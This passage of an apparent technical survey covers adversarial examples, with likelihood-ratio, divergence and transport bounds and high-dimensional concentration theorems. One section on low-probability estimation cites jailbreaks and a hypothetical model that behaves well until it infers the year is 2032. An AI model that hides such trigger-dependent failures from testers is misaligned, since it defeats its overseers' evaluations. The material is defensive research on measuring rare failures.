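z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z,

where z is the clean embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of clean embeddings and λ is a positive number. Each component of z along a principal direction with variance v is multiplied by λ/(v + λ). With λ = 1, a component with variance 9 shrinks to a tenth and one with variance 0.01 hardly changes, so the low-variance directions hold a larger share of the total. Tests on CLIP with ImageNet photographs found the predicted shift towards directions that clean images rarely use.

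The shift may help with detection, but the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the network that computes the embedding. An image whose pixels are only slightly unusual can therefore have an unusual embedding. Neither paper overturns the results from synthetic data, which are still the only ones where the experimenters knew the manifold.

### The studies compared

The table orders the experiments roughly by how well the researchers knew the manifold. Most of the older ones used networks that are very small by current standards.

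| Study | Manifold | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, 2018 | Known: circles | Nearly all perturbations are within 20° of the normal directions | In high codimension, random directions are too |
| Gilmer and colleagues, 2018 | Known: two spheres in 500 dimensions | Attacks confined to the sphere find errors at an average distance of 0.18 | The inputs are not images |
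| Kindermans and Staats, 2022 | Known: curves drawn by a program | Accuracy is 12.86% under pixel attacks and 94.8% under on-manifold attacks | One artificial task, and the on-manifold search may be weak |
| Gal and Smith, 2018 | Known: digits generated from two numbers | Density falls as images become adversarial | Density depends on the decoder's pixel noise |
| Stutz and colleagues, 2018 | Known for letters, approximated for other data | Ordinary attacks leave almost at a right angle; on-manifold attacks follow test error | Random perturbations would also leave almost at a right angle |
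| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | Approximated by generative models and principal components | Latent attacks defeat networks trained on pixel attacks | Budgets differ, and the approximations include off-manifold directions |
| Srinivas and colleagues, 2023 | Approximated by an autoencoder | Robust training first reduces off-manifold sensitivity | Random noise in place of attacks |
| *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, 2024 | Approximated tangent directions | Perturbations with a large normal part raise the training loss most | A correlation, which does not isolate the cause |
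| *NatADiff*, 2025 | Approximated by a diffusion model | Generated adversarial images fall between two classes | Relies on features of the network that guided the attack |
| *GeoDetect*, 2026 | Approximated in CLIP's embedding space | Adversarial embeddings shift towards rarely used directions | Describes embeddings and not the images themselves |

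## Bounding the loss on perturbed inputs with a likelihood ratio

Ordinary attacks usually move inputs to regions where natural data are rare, so a test set of natural inputs contains few examples from those regions. If the natural density there is above zero, a low clean loss still limits the model's expected loss under attack. The limit depends on the likelihood ratio q(x′)/p(x′), which is the density of attacked inputs at x′ divided by the density of natural inputs there.

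### The change-of-measure inequality

Take one model and one attack on it. Assume that the attack leaves correct labels unchanged and that the loss L is never negative. If p is above zero wherever q is, we can multiply and divide by p inside the expected loss under attack:

E_Q[L] = ∫ L(x) · q(x) dx = ∫ L(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx = E_P[ L · q/p ].

The loss under attack is therefore a weighted average of the loss on natural inputs. No weight exceeds C, the largest value of q/p, so

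E_Q[L] ≤ C · E_P[L].

If an attack makes no input more than 10 times as common as it is naturally, a model with a clean error of 0.1% has an error of at most 1% under that attack. The argument doesn't depend on the model's architecture, the attack's method or how we measure perturbation size. If the same input can have different correct labels, p and q must be joint densities of the input and label.

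The bound is often loose, because the expected loss under Q depends on q/p only at inputs where the model errs. Dividing E_Q[L] by E_P[L] gives the average of q/p weighted by the loss. An attack could make an input a million times more common without adding to the expected loss, provided the model is right about that input. However, attackers choose inputs by their loss, so they tend to raise q/p where the loss is high.

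C is also specific to one attack on one model. Retraining the model changes which inputs it gets wrong, and an attack that follows the new gradients will produce a different Q, which can change C. Halving the clean loss therefore does not necessarily halve the bound.

### Inputs outside the support

If an attack produces inputs with zero natural density, such as the characters with greyed background pixels that Stutz and colleagues described, the ratio there is infinite and clean loss provides no information about them. The best general bound treats every such input as a total failure:

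E_Q[L] ≤ C_in · E_P[L] + M · ν.

Here C_in is the largest ratio where p is above zero, M is the largest possible loss, and ν is the share of attacked inputs that land where p is zero.

Suppose that the unperturbed x₂ in the running example always lies between −0.03 and 0.03. The classifier errs on an input with label +1 only if x₂ is below −0.05, so its clean error is zero and the bound reduces to the extra term, ν. A shift of 0.02 moves 16% of inputs outside the range but causes no errors. A shift of 0.05 moves 98% outside and causes errors on half. Because the clean error is zero in both cases, we cannot use it to determine which attack is harmful.

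The same split works for ratios that are merely large. Choose any threshold T, apply the basic inequality where q/p is at most T, and count everything else as a total failure:

E_Q[L] ≤ T · E_P[L] + M · Q(q/p > T).

This needs no finite C. It requires only that attacked inputs rarely land where the ratio exceeds T.

### Softer bounds on the ratio

Instead of its largest value, we can bound an average of the ratio. Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product by averages of powers of its factors, gives for any order α > 1 and any loss between 0 and M

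E_Q[L] ≤ ( E_P[(q/p)^α] )^(1/α) · ( E_P[L] )^((α−1)/α) · M^(1/α).

The first factor measures how far Q is from P. Its logarithm is a multiple of the Rényi divergence of order α, which is log E_P[(q/p)^α] divided by α − 1. As α goes to infinity, the bound returns to C times the clean loss.

With α = 2 and M = 1, Hölder's inequality becomes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the bound is

E_Q[L] ≤ √( E_P[(q/p)²] · E_P[L] ).

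This is the chi-squared version of the bound, because the variance of the ratio q/p under P is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P. The ratio averages 1 over natural inputs, so its variance is E_P[(q/p)²] − 1. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) states the same formula for ratios between label frequencies.

Using an average has a price, because the clean loss now enters with an exponent below 1. In the chi-squared bound, a clean error 100 times smaller improves the guarantee only 10 times. The total variation bound goes further and adds a term that doesn't depend on the clean loss at all:

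E_Q[L] ≤ E_P[L] + M · TV(P, Q).

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It always lies between 0 and 1, even if Q has mass outside the support of P, so the bound holds whenever the loss is bounded. The bound is useful only when P and Q are nearly the same distribution.

### Origins in domain adaptation

The Rényi bound comes from research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one distribution and used on another. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012, first presented in 2009) considers several source domains, such as reviews of films, books and restaurants, each with its own model. The aim is to predict well on a further domain, such as travel reviews, that has little or no labelled data.

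Their solution weights each model's prediction by how likely its domain is to have produced the input. If the target distribution is a mixture of the sources, the combined model's loss is no greater than the largest loss any model has on its own source. For other targets, they use the Hölder bound with the Rényi divergence between the target and the nearest mixture. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) extended this result to regression.

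Mansour and colleagues also proved that the bound is almost tight. For any model with some clean error, they constructed a target distribution that makes the model's errors r times as common and everything else slightly rarer, with r as large as the divergence limit allows. In the running example, with the chi-squared divergence of a 0.02 shift, r is about 13,700 and the error comes within 1% of the bound. But this target only reweights natural inputs, and an attacker with a limited budget may be unable to produce it. A better bound has to use more information about Q than its divergence.

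*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) studies using the ratio to estimate a loss from a finite sample. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each natural example by q/p, so that the average estimates E_Q[L]. The paper describes simple cases where this fails, and proves guarantees for unbounded ratios if E_P[(q/p)²] is finite.

A finite second moment can still be very large, as in the running example. Estimating the error under a shift of 0.02 to within about 10% would take 74,000 attacked inputs, or 475 million reweighted natural ones. Nearly all the natural inputs contribute zero to the estimate, and the few errors among them have weights in the thousands.

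Unbounded ratios are common. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, note that even ordinary distributions can give importance weights with no suitable bounding function. Whether the ratio is bounded also affects training. According to *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023), if the ratio is bounded, a kernel method's squared error on the target is at most a constant times its error on the source, and ordinary unweighted training is optimal. If only the ratio's second moment is bounded, that inequality may fail, and unweighted training still converges to the right answer but is no longer optimal.

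The second moment can be infinite too. For two Gaussians where the target is wider than the source, *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows that the ratio has a fat tail and that its moments exist only below order

σ_Q² / (σ_Q² − σ_P²).

In the running example, an attack that multiplies x₂ by 1.5 puts this limit at 1.8, so the chi-squared bound, which uses order 2, is infinite. Yet the attack is weak and raises the error only to 0.04%. A Rényi bound of order 1.75 is still finite and limits the error to at most 0.29%.

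### The running example under five bounds

Suppose now that the attacker shifts x₂ by a fixed amount s against the label. For label +1, the log-ratio at a perturbed input is

log q/p = −(s/σ²)·x₂ − s²/(2σ²), with σ = 0.01.

This grows without limit as x₂ falls, so C is infinite for every shift, however small, and the bound C × clean error is useless. The average in the Rényi bound is finite at every order, because E_P[(q/p)^α] equals exp(α(α−1)s²/(2σ²)). The table compares the bounds with the actual error, starting from a clean error of about 3 in 10 million.

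| | Shift 0.02 | Shift 0.03 | Shift 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.13% | 2.3% | 16% |
| C × clean error | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.40% | 4.8% | above 100% |
| Rényi, best order | 0.23% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Ratio threshold, best T | 0.20% | 3.2% | 20% |
| Total variation | 68% | 87% | 95% |

At a shift of 0.02, E_P[(q/p)²] is e⁴, about 55, and the chi-squared bound is three times the true error. At 0.04, the same average is e¹⁶, nearly 9 million, and the bound is 1.6, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The best Rényi order falls from 2.7 to 1.4 over this range because high powers of the ratio grow too fast under larger shifts.

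The threshold version gives the best bound, with T near 4,400 for the smallest shift and 200,000 for the largest. The Neyman–Pearson lemma would improve on it by giving the exact worst case for a known P and Q.

These bounds work only because we know both densities exactly and the clean error, 3 in 10 million, is small enough to offset a large ratio. With a clean error of 1%, the chi-squared bound would be 74% at a shift of 0.02 and vacuous at 0.03. Image classifiers usually have a clean error of about 1% or higher, and their inputs have many thin directions in which the ratio can grow.

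### Limits on what any learner can do

Likelihood ratios can also give lower bounds, which limit how well any learning method can perform. Le Cam's method, a standard tool in statistics, compares two possible data distributions, P₁ and P₂. If samples from them look alike, no method can reliably tell which one it faces, so it must sometimes answer wrongly. With n samples, the expected error in the worse case is at least

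(distance between the two right answers / 4) × overlap,

where the overlap is ∫ min(p₁ⁿ, p₂ⁿ). It is 1 if the samples have the same distribution in both cases and 0 if a sample always reveals its source.

Xu, Bello and Honorio (2020), in *A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications*, extended the method to an adversary who corrupts the training data. The learner receives samples from Q but must estimate a property of P, such as its mean. The overlap in the formula becomes overlap + A, where A lies between 0 and

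TV(P₁ⁿ, Q₁ⁿ) + TV(P₂ⁿ, Q₂ⁿ).

The density ratio enters when they bound A. For Gaussian data with uniform noise between −c and c added to every coordinate, Xu and colleagues use

KL(P‖Q) ≤ E_P[ log p(x) / p(x + c·sign(x)) ],

with x measured from the mean. The right-hand side is the average fall in log-density when every coordinate moves outward by c. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance for n samples to √(n·KL/2).

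Small variance off the manifold inflates this limit. In the running example, moving x₂ outward by 0.01 lowers log-density by 1.3 nats on average. If the natural standard deviation of x₂ were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same move would cost 58 nats. For noise that is itself Gaussian, with a mean of length at most c, Xu and colleagues obtain

TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ c·√n / (2·√λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest variance of the data in any direction. To keep this below 0.01 with 10,000 samples and a standard deviation of 0.01, c must not exceed two millionths.

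Thin data do not necessarily make learning harder in absolute terms, however. When the task is to estimate a mean, the bound of Xu and colleagues is

√λ_min / (8√n) × (1/√e + 2A).

The prefactor shrinks with λ_min. Substituting the limit on A shows that the adversary's contribution is at most c/4, whatever the variance. Low-variance directions make this contribution larger only relative to the very small error the learner would have without the perturbation.

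The theorem also gives only an upper bound on A, which could be zero. A large density ratio therefore allows for serious damage but does not prove that an adversary can cause it. Because the adversary acts on training data, the theorem does not bound a trained model's loss on attacked test inputs.

The uniform-noise inequality holds for independent coordinates, but it can also fail when coordinates are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. If a point lies on a thin diagonal sheet, most of the noise moves it off the sheet, where density is much lower than at the outward corner x + c·sign(x). The formula does not account for off-manifold directions unless they line up with the coordinate axes.

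### Transport bounds

A likelihood ratio compares how often the same input occurs under P and Q, so it ignores how close two different inputs are. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) illustrates this with two distributions that differ only by a tiny shift but have an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence. Transport bounds use how far inputs move rather than their density.

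Suppose the loss changes by at most K for each unit of distance, which makes K its Lipschitz constant. Moving an input by at most ε then adds at most Kε to its loss. Averaging over natural inputs gives

adversarial risk ≤ clean loss + K·ε.

The bound covers every attack within the budget, including those that move inputs outside the support. If an attack moves some inputs further than others, we can replace ε with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q.

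The error rate has no finite K because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. A ramp loss avoids this jump. In the running example, the margin is m = y·(x₁ + 20·x₂), and the ramp loss is 1 − m, cut off at 0 and 1. This loss changes by at most 20 per unit of x₂, and its value on clean inputs is 0.08. For a shift of 0.02, the transport bound is 0.08 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.48, while the actual ramp loss is 0.40.

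If x₂ had no natural variation, natural inputs would occupy only two points and every shifted input would be outside the support. Any bound based on the ratio would then give the useless value 1. The transport bound would be 0.40, which equals the actual loss.

The transport bound is much looser as a bound on the error rate. The ramp loss is never below the error, so 0.48 is a valid limit, but the actual error at that shift is 0.13% and the chi-squared bound is 0.40%. At a shift of 0.04, the transport bound is the better of the two, at 0.88, because the chi-squared bound is vacuous.

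The term K·ε does not shrink with the clean loss, so a better score on natural inputs barely improves the guarantee. In the running example, K is the weight on x₂, which is also what makes the classifier vulnerable. A strong transport bound requires reducing the model's sensitivity, and for a deep network even computing a good value of K is difficult.

### Sets that combine both kinds of shift

Compared with the training data, some kinds of real input may be more common and others may be slightly shifted. Robust optimisation handles this with an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that might be the real one. Training then minimises the worst expected loss over the set. Adversarial training is the case in which each training input may move by up to ε.

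Bennouna and Van Parys argue that the usual sets of distributions each protect against only one problem. A set based on Kullback–Leibler divergence guards efficiently against having too few samples, but if the true distribution is continuous, any noise in the data means the set no longer contains it. A Wasserstein set handles small movements of the data points but is inefficient against sampling error. Bennouna and Van Parys also want protection against a small share of wholly corrupted data.

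The proposal combines the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Lévy–Prokhorov metric. Under this metric, two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving most of the probability a short distance and a small remainder any distance.

The bounds derived above combine just as easily. Suppose Q arises from P by reweighting natural inputs with a ratio of at most C, moving each by at most ε, and replacing a share η with anything at all. Then

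E_Q[L] ≤ C·E_P[L] + K·ε + M·η.

If 90% of inputs in the running example have label +1 instead of 50%, C is 1.8. If the attacker also shifts x₂ by 0.02, the bound on the ramp loss is 1.8 × 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.54. A ratio bound alone would be infinite, because it would also have to account for the shift.

### Why very small failure probabilities matter

When C is large, a guarantee requires a very small clean error. Under a shift of 0.05 in the running example, the ratio at x₂ = −0.05 is about 270,000. If that were the ratio's largest value, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% under attack would require a clean error below 4 in 100 million. To establish this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 80 million natural inputs without a failure.

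Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, study how to estimate such probabilities without relying on finding failures by chance. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model produces a precisely defined bad output on a given input distribution, when that output is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. They give distribution shift as a main reason to study the problem, with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a language model's safety training, as an example. Hilton (2025) also says in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, that a tiny probability can rise a lot under distribution shift.

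One family of methods runs the change of measure in reverse. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q on which failures are common, then reweights them:

Pr_P[failure] = E_Q[ (p/q) · 1(failure) ],

where 1(failure) is 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. In the running example, shifting x₂ by 0.05 makes half of all inputs fail. With the weights p/q, about 570 of these attacked inputs are enough to estimate the natural error of 3 in 10 million to within 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 350 million inputs. The attack works as a measuring instrument here because we know both densities.

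Wu and Hilton tested this approach on transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any current language model. The "bad output" was an arbitrary token that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. The true probabilities came from about 4 billion runs per input distribution.

They tried two importance samplers. One used gradients to adjust each input token's probability independently of the others. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, guided by the model's score for the target token.

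Of the methods tested that don't require any observed failures, quadratic logit decomposition performed best. It splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into about 4 billion synthetic ones. Sorting makes it possible to count the failures among them without checking each pair.

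Importance sampling gave the best estimates, with the independent-token version ahead on the smaller models and the random-walk version ahead on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came next and also beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their inputs consisted of independently chosen tokens. They also acknowledge that a single unwanted token would be easy to filter out in practice, whereas the failures that worry them involve long outputs or actions.

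They are still interested in methods that work without searching for failures, because some failures are infeasible to find. A model might fail only on inputs whose cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, equals a particular value. Nobody could find such an input, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how often one occurs. The two approaches also lead to different training methods. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, since it uses the failures that the search finds. Training a model to lower an estimate based on activations could work without any examples of failure.

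A good estimate under P is not enough if deployment inputs have a very different distribution. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) acknowledges that an estimate on a fixed distribution may be a poor guide to how often a system fails in practice. It suggests adding noise to the training distribution, or having testers and other AI systems generate realistic inputs, and estimating the failure probability on this broader distribution.

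Broadening P to a uniform distribution over all 8-bit images makes C finite for any attack, because every image then has some probability. But if an attack always produced one particular MNIST-sized image, that image would be 10¹⁸⁸⁸ times as common as under P, and multiplying any realistic failure probability by that number gives a useless bound. P therefore has to put a reasonable share of its probability on the inputs that will actually occur.

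Hilton illustrates the difficulty with a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write convincing news articles from 2032. They could instead randomise the details they don't know, such as the president's name, so that a small share of the articles is convincing, and then estimate the failure probability on that distribution. An audience member asked why an ordinary distribution should represent an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, because it also depends on someone imagining plausible situations.

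More recent research has produced better estimators for restricted cases. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with a Gaussian input distribution and track its cumulants through each layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's mean, spread and departures from a Gaussian shape.

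On random networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues' method estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. With so few samples, ordinary sampling would nearly always have returned zero. The method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and Wu and colleagues do not expect it to work well throughout training.

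*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event in a trained language model into a sequence of more likely steps. If six successive steps each have a probability of one in ten, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each step is easy to sample. The method searches over the model's internal activations, so it must first fit a distribution to them. Splitting gives an unbiased estimate in its ideal form, but here that guarantee holds only as far as the fitted distribution matches the real one. If the mismatch makes the estimate ten times too low, the bound on the loss under attack will also be ten times too low.

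## Why a worst-case attacker can make the ratio large without lowering density

An attacker can raise the likelihood ratio by sending inputs from a wide area into a small one. The inputs in the small area are then much more common under attack than in nature, even if their natural density is as high as anywhere else. A large constant C in the bound therefore does not prove that an attack moves inputs to places of low density.

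### A density fall multiplied by a contraction

Dohmatob (2020), in *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption*, treats an attacker as a map T that takes each input x to some T(x) within the budget. If T is smooth, the density of the attacked inputs follows from a change of variables. A small region of volume v around x holds natural probability p(x)·v. The map carries this probability into a region of volume |det DT(x)|·v, where DT(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T at x. Dividing the probability by the new volume, summing over every input that lands on x′, and comparing with p(x′) gives

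q(x′)/p(x′) = Σ [ p(x)/p(x′) ] / |det DT(x)|, summed over all x with T(x) = x′.

Each term is the pointwise density ratio multiplied by a contraction factor, 1/|det DT(x)|, which is above 1 where the attack squeezes volume.

A fixed shift, such as the move from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = −0.05 in the running example, does not contract the input space. Its determinant is 1 and only one input maps to each x′, so both ratios were about 270,000 in that example.

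Suppose the attacker instead squeezes the inputs with x₂ between −0.01 and 0 into the interval from −0.051 to −0.05. No input moves further than before, and the density ratio at −0.05 is still 270,000. But the inputs now occupy an interval a tenth as long, so the likelihood ratio at −0.05 is ten times larger, or 2.7 million.

Contraction alone can make the ratio infinite. An attacker who moves each input the shortest distance that changes its prediction puts all the inputs on the decision boundary, which has no volume. The determinant is then zero, and C is infinite even if natural inputs are common near the boundary. A map that moves inputs off the support also makes the ratio infinite, even without contraction, because p(x′) = 0 there.

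### Crowding inputs into a small error region

Suppose a model errs on one natural input in a million, and half of all natural inputs lie within ε of an input it gets wrong. The attacker moves this half into the error region. This raises the region's probability from 1/1,000,000 to 1/2, so the average ratio q/p over the natural inputs in that region is 500,000, and the expected 0–1 loss is 1/2.

An attacker can make the likelihood ratio large without moving inputs to regions of lower natural density. Suppose natural inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the model errs only on an interval one millionth long that starts at 0.5, and the attacker can move each input by up to 0.25. The attacker can then move the half of the inputs around the error interval into it, spreading them evenly. The natural density is 1 everywhere, so the likelihood ratio of 500,000 in that interval comes entirely from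 contraction. Multiplying this ratio by the clean error of one millionth gives exactly one half, which is the error under this attack, so the bound is tight.

On a line, this attack needs a budget of a quarter of the range. In many dimensions a tiny budget is enough, because contractions in different coordinates multiply. Suppose images have 3,072 pixel values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the attacker fades every image towards mid-grey by 0.43%. No pixel value moves by more than about half a grey level out of 255. The faded images fill a cube with only two millionths of the original volume, so their density inside that cube is 500,000 times that of the original images. If the model made errors on every image in the smaller cube and nowhere else, its error rate would be 2 in a million on clean images and 100% under attack.

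An attack can even raise an input's density. Suppose natural inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of 3,072 dimensions, and the model errs only within 52.1σ of the mean, where about one natural input in a million falls. The typical distance from the mean is 55.4σ and hardly varies, so half of all inputs lie within 3.3σ of the error region. Moving a typical input inwards by 3.3σ raises its density under the natural distribution by a factor of e^179. Shrinking all inputs in the same proportion contracts volume by a factor of e^190, so the density of the attacked distribution rises by more than the natural density does. The likelihood ratio is about 80,000 at the edge of the error region and higher further in, with an average of 500,000. A detector that rejects low-density inputs would miss this attack.

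Dohmatob's definition implies that, for the 0–1 loss, adversarial risk is the probability that a natural input lies within ε of a misclassified one. Dividing this risk by the clean error gives the factor by which the best attacker can multiply that error. A test on natural inputs estimates only the clean error, so it cannot measure this factor.

Experiments suggest that the regions where a classifier errs are small but lie close to real images. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations, each up to twice the length of the attack, to every vulnerable image. These random perturbations caused at least one misclassification for only 0.17% of the vulnerable images.

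Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary near an image is flat, random noise crosses it with a probability that shrinks exponentially with dimension. A flat boundary does not explain all of their results, because with noise up to ten times the attack's length it would produce at least one error on about 3 images in 100,000, but they found errors on 41%. The boundary probably bends, or the noise reaches other error regions. The experiment also does not measure q/p, because random noise samples the volume around an image and not the natural distribution.

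### Why high dimension makes crowding likely

Several theorems show that in high dimensions, almost every point is close to any region that is not too small. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al.) gives a short proof for data on the unit sphere in n dimensions. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, by which the set of points within distance ε of any region covering at least half the sphere is at least as large as the set of points within ε of a hemisphere.

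Choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. The other labels then cover at least half. By the inequality, the part of the sphere further than ε from all of these other labels is at most

√(π/8) · exp( −(n−1)ε²/2 ).

An input of class c is safe only if it lies in this part, since otherwise the classifier gets it wrong or a move of at most ε changes the prediction. Let V be the highest density of class c divided by the uniform density on the sphere. The probability that an input of class c is safe is then at most V times the safe part's share of the sphere, so the probability that it is unsafe is at least

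1 − V · √(π/8) · exp( −(n−1)ε²/2 ).

For uniform data, V = 1. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, all but about 1 input in 10 million is unsafe, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as north.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a similar result for perturbations that stay inside the support of the data. They assume that a generator g turns a d-dimensional Gaussian code z into an image, and that moving the code by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose prediction changes within distance η, without leaving the generator's range, is at least

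1 − √(π/2) · exp( −(η/L)²/2 ).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. After rescaling so that images and codes have the same average length, that length is at least √(d−1). If L is 1, a perturbation of size 2L is about 20% of an image's length for 100-dimensional codes and 2% for 10,000-dimensional ones. More classes make the attack easier. At η = L, the more general form of the theorem gives at least 68% for two equally common classes and 89% for ten.

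The two-class bound is exact if the classes meet at z₁ = 0 and g preserves distances. The attacker then moves z₁ towards zero, where the density of codes is highest, so every step raises the density.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, starts from the model's error rate instead of the size of its classes. He assumes that moving the distribution P of one class onto any other distribution R requires a root-mean-square distance of at most

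σ · √( 2 · KL(R‖P) ).

A Gaussian satisfies this if its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. Now let R₁ be the inputs of the class that the model gets wrong, and R₂ the inputs further than ε from any error. If the error rate is e, the divergence of R₁ from P is log(1/e). If a share a of the inputs survives the attack, the divergence of R₂ is log(1/a). The two groups are at least ε apart, so the triangle inequality gives

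ε ≤ σ·√(2 log(1/e)) + σ·√(2 log(1/a)).

Solving for a shows that accuracy falls at a Gaussian rate once ε exceeds σ√(2 log(1/e)). For an error rate of one in a million, this threshold is 5.3σ, and an attack with a budget of 6.4σ causes errors on at least half of the inputs. By comparison, a typical Gaussian input in 3,072 dimensions has length 55σ. The crowding example's condition that half of the inputs lie within ε of an error is therefore likely to hold in high dimensions, at least for Gaussian data.

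This theorem applies to the Adversarial Spheres. Density is constant on each sphere, so any increase in the ratio there comes from contraction. For the inner sphere and an error rate of 1 in 10 million, Dohmatob's bound implies that the average distance to an error is at most 0.31. Gilmer and colleagues found an average distance of 0.18.

The results of Shafahi et al. and Fawzi et al. guarantee only that the prediction changes. If the classes touch, even a perfect classifier changes its prediction at the border, where the correct label also changes. Fawzi et al. apply the same argument to human vision and conclude that if small perturbations do not fool people, smooth generators with high-dimensional codes cannot correctly describe natural images.

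The shape of the boundary also matters. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares two tasks on uniform data in the cube of all images with d pixel values between 0 and 1. In both tasks, the density is the same everywhere in the cube and the best classifier has zero clean error. In the first, the label depends on whether the first pixel value exceeds 1/2, and an attacker who can change each value by up to ε can change the prediction on only a share 2ε of inputs. In the second, the label depends on whether the sum of all values exceeds d/2, and the same attacker succeeds on a share of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, these shares are 6% and at least 92%.

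### Why the theorem fails on a thin manifold

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for the cube of images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. With a misprint in the exponent corrected, the probability that an input of class c is unsafe under a Euclidean budget ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the maximum density of the class. U has the same role as V on the sphere. Geometry limits the volume of the safe region, and multiplying by U turns that volume into a limit on the probability of the class there. This is the change-of-measure inequality again, with the uniform distribution as the base and U as the constant.

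If the class lies on a thin manifold, U is infinite and the bound gives no information, because an arbitrarily small safe region can contain the whole class.

The bound can fail even when the density is finite. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the bound on ImageNet with ε = 10, where it fails if U exceeds about 10¹³⁸. Each image has 150,528 pixel values, so U would exceed that limit if the values in one class never went above 0.997. Real images are far more concentrated than this.

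The proposed fix of thickening the manifold with pixel noise does not help much. Uniform noise of up to 8 grey levels in either direction gives a maximum density of 16 per normal direction. For a CIFAR-sized image with nearly all directions normal to the manifold, the bound would need a budget of about 52. This is close to the cube's diagonal of 55, so the bound is finite but useless.

A model can be unsafe even when the bound is uninformative. When the running example has 400 thin coordinates, the theorem requires a budget longer than the diagonal of a 400-dimensional cube, but a perturbation of length 0.05 reaches the decision boundary.

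The theorem is also weak for the L∞ budgets that most experiments use. For ε below 1, the cube bound is no stronger under L∞ than under the Euclidean norm, although an L∞ budget allows much longer perturbations. No general theorem can do much better, because in the one-pixel task of Ding and colleagues, expanding half of the cube by ε along a single coordinate adds very little volume.

These limits depend on U as well as on dimension. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that if every classifier on the original images is vulnerable at distance ε, every classifier on the enlarged images is vulnerable at distance bε, which is the same change per pixel. U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. In experiments, adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, while ordinary networks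 became much more vulnerable on the larger images. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks on 56 × 56 MNIST, although the two datasets have almost the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the lower U of the more varied CIFAR-10 images.

### Data in small volumes

Pal and colleagues studied when a robust classifier can exist, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) summarise their answer in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. At least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, at a rate that depends on the budget. This is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart. The running example, with its two thin and distant clusters, meets both conditions, and the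 sign of x₁ is a robust classifier for it.

Ding and colleagues calculate that, for uniform data with ten equally common classes, a Euclidean perturbation of length 0.5 can change the prediction on at least 94% of inputs. But on MNIST with every pixel rounded to black or white, they trained a network with 97.65% clean accuracy and a provable error of at most 3% under attack. The theorem's conclusion therefore does not carry over to every image dataset. On ordinary MNIST, the same method guaranteed only that the error was at most 37.7%, so the result depends heavily on how the pixel values are distributed.

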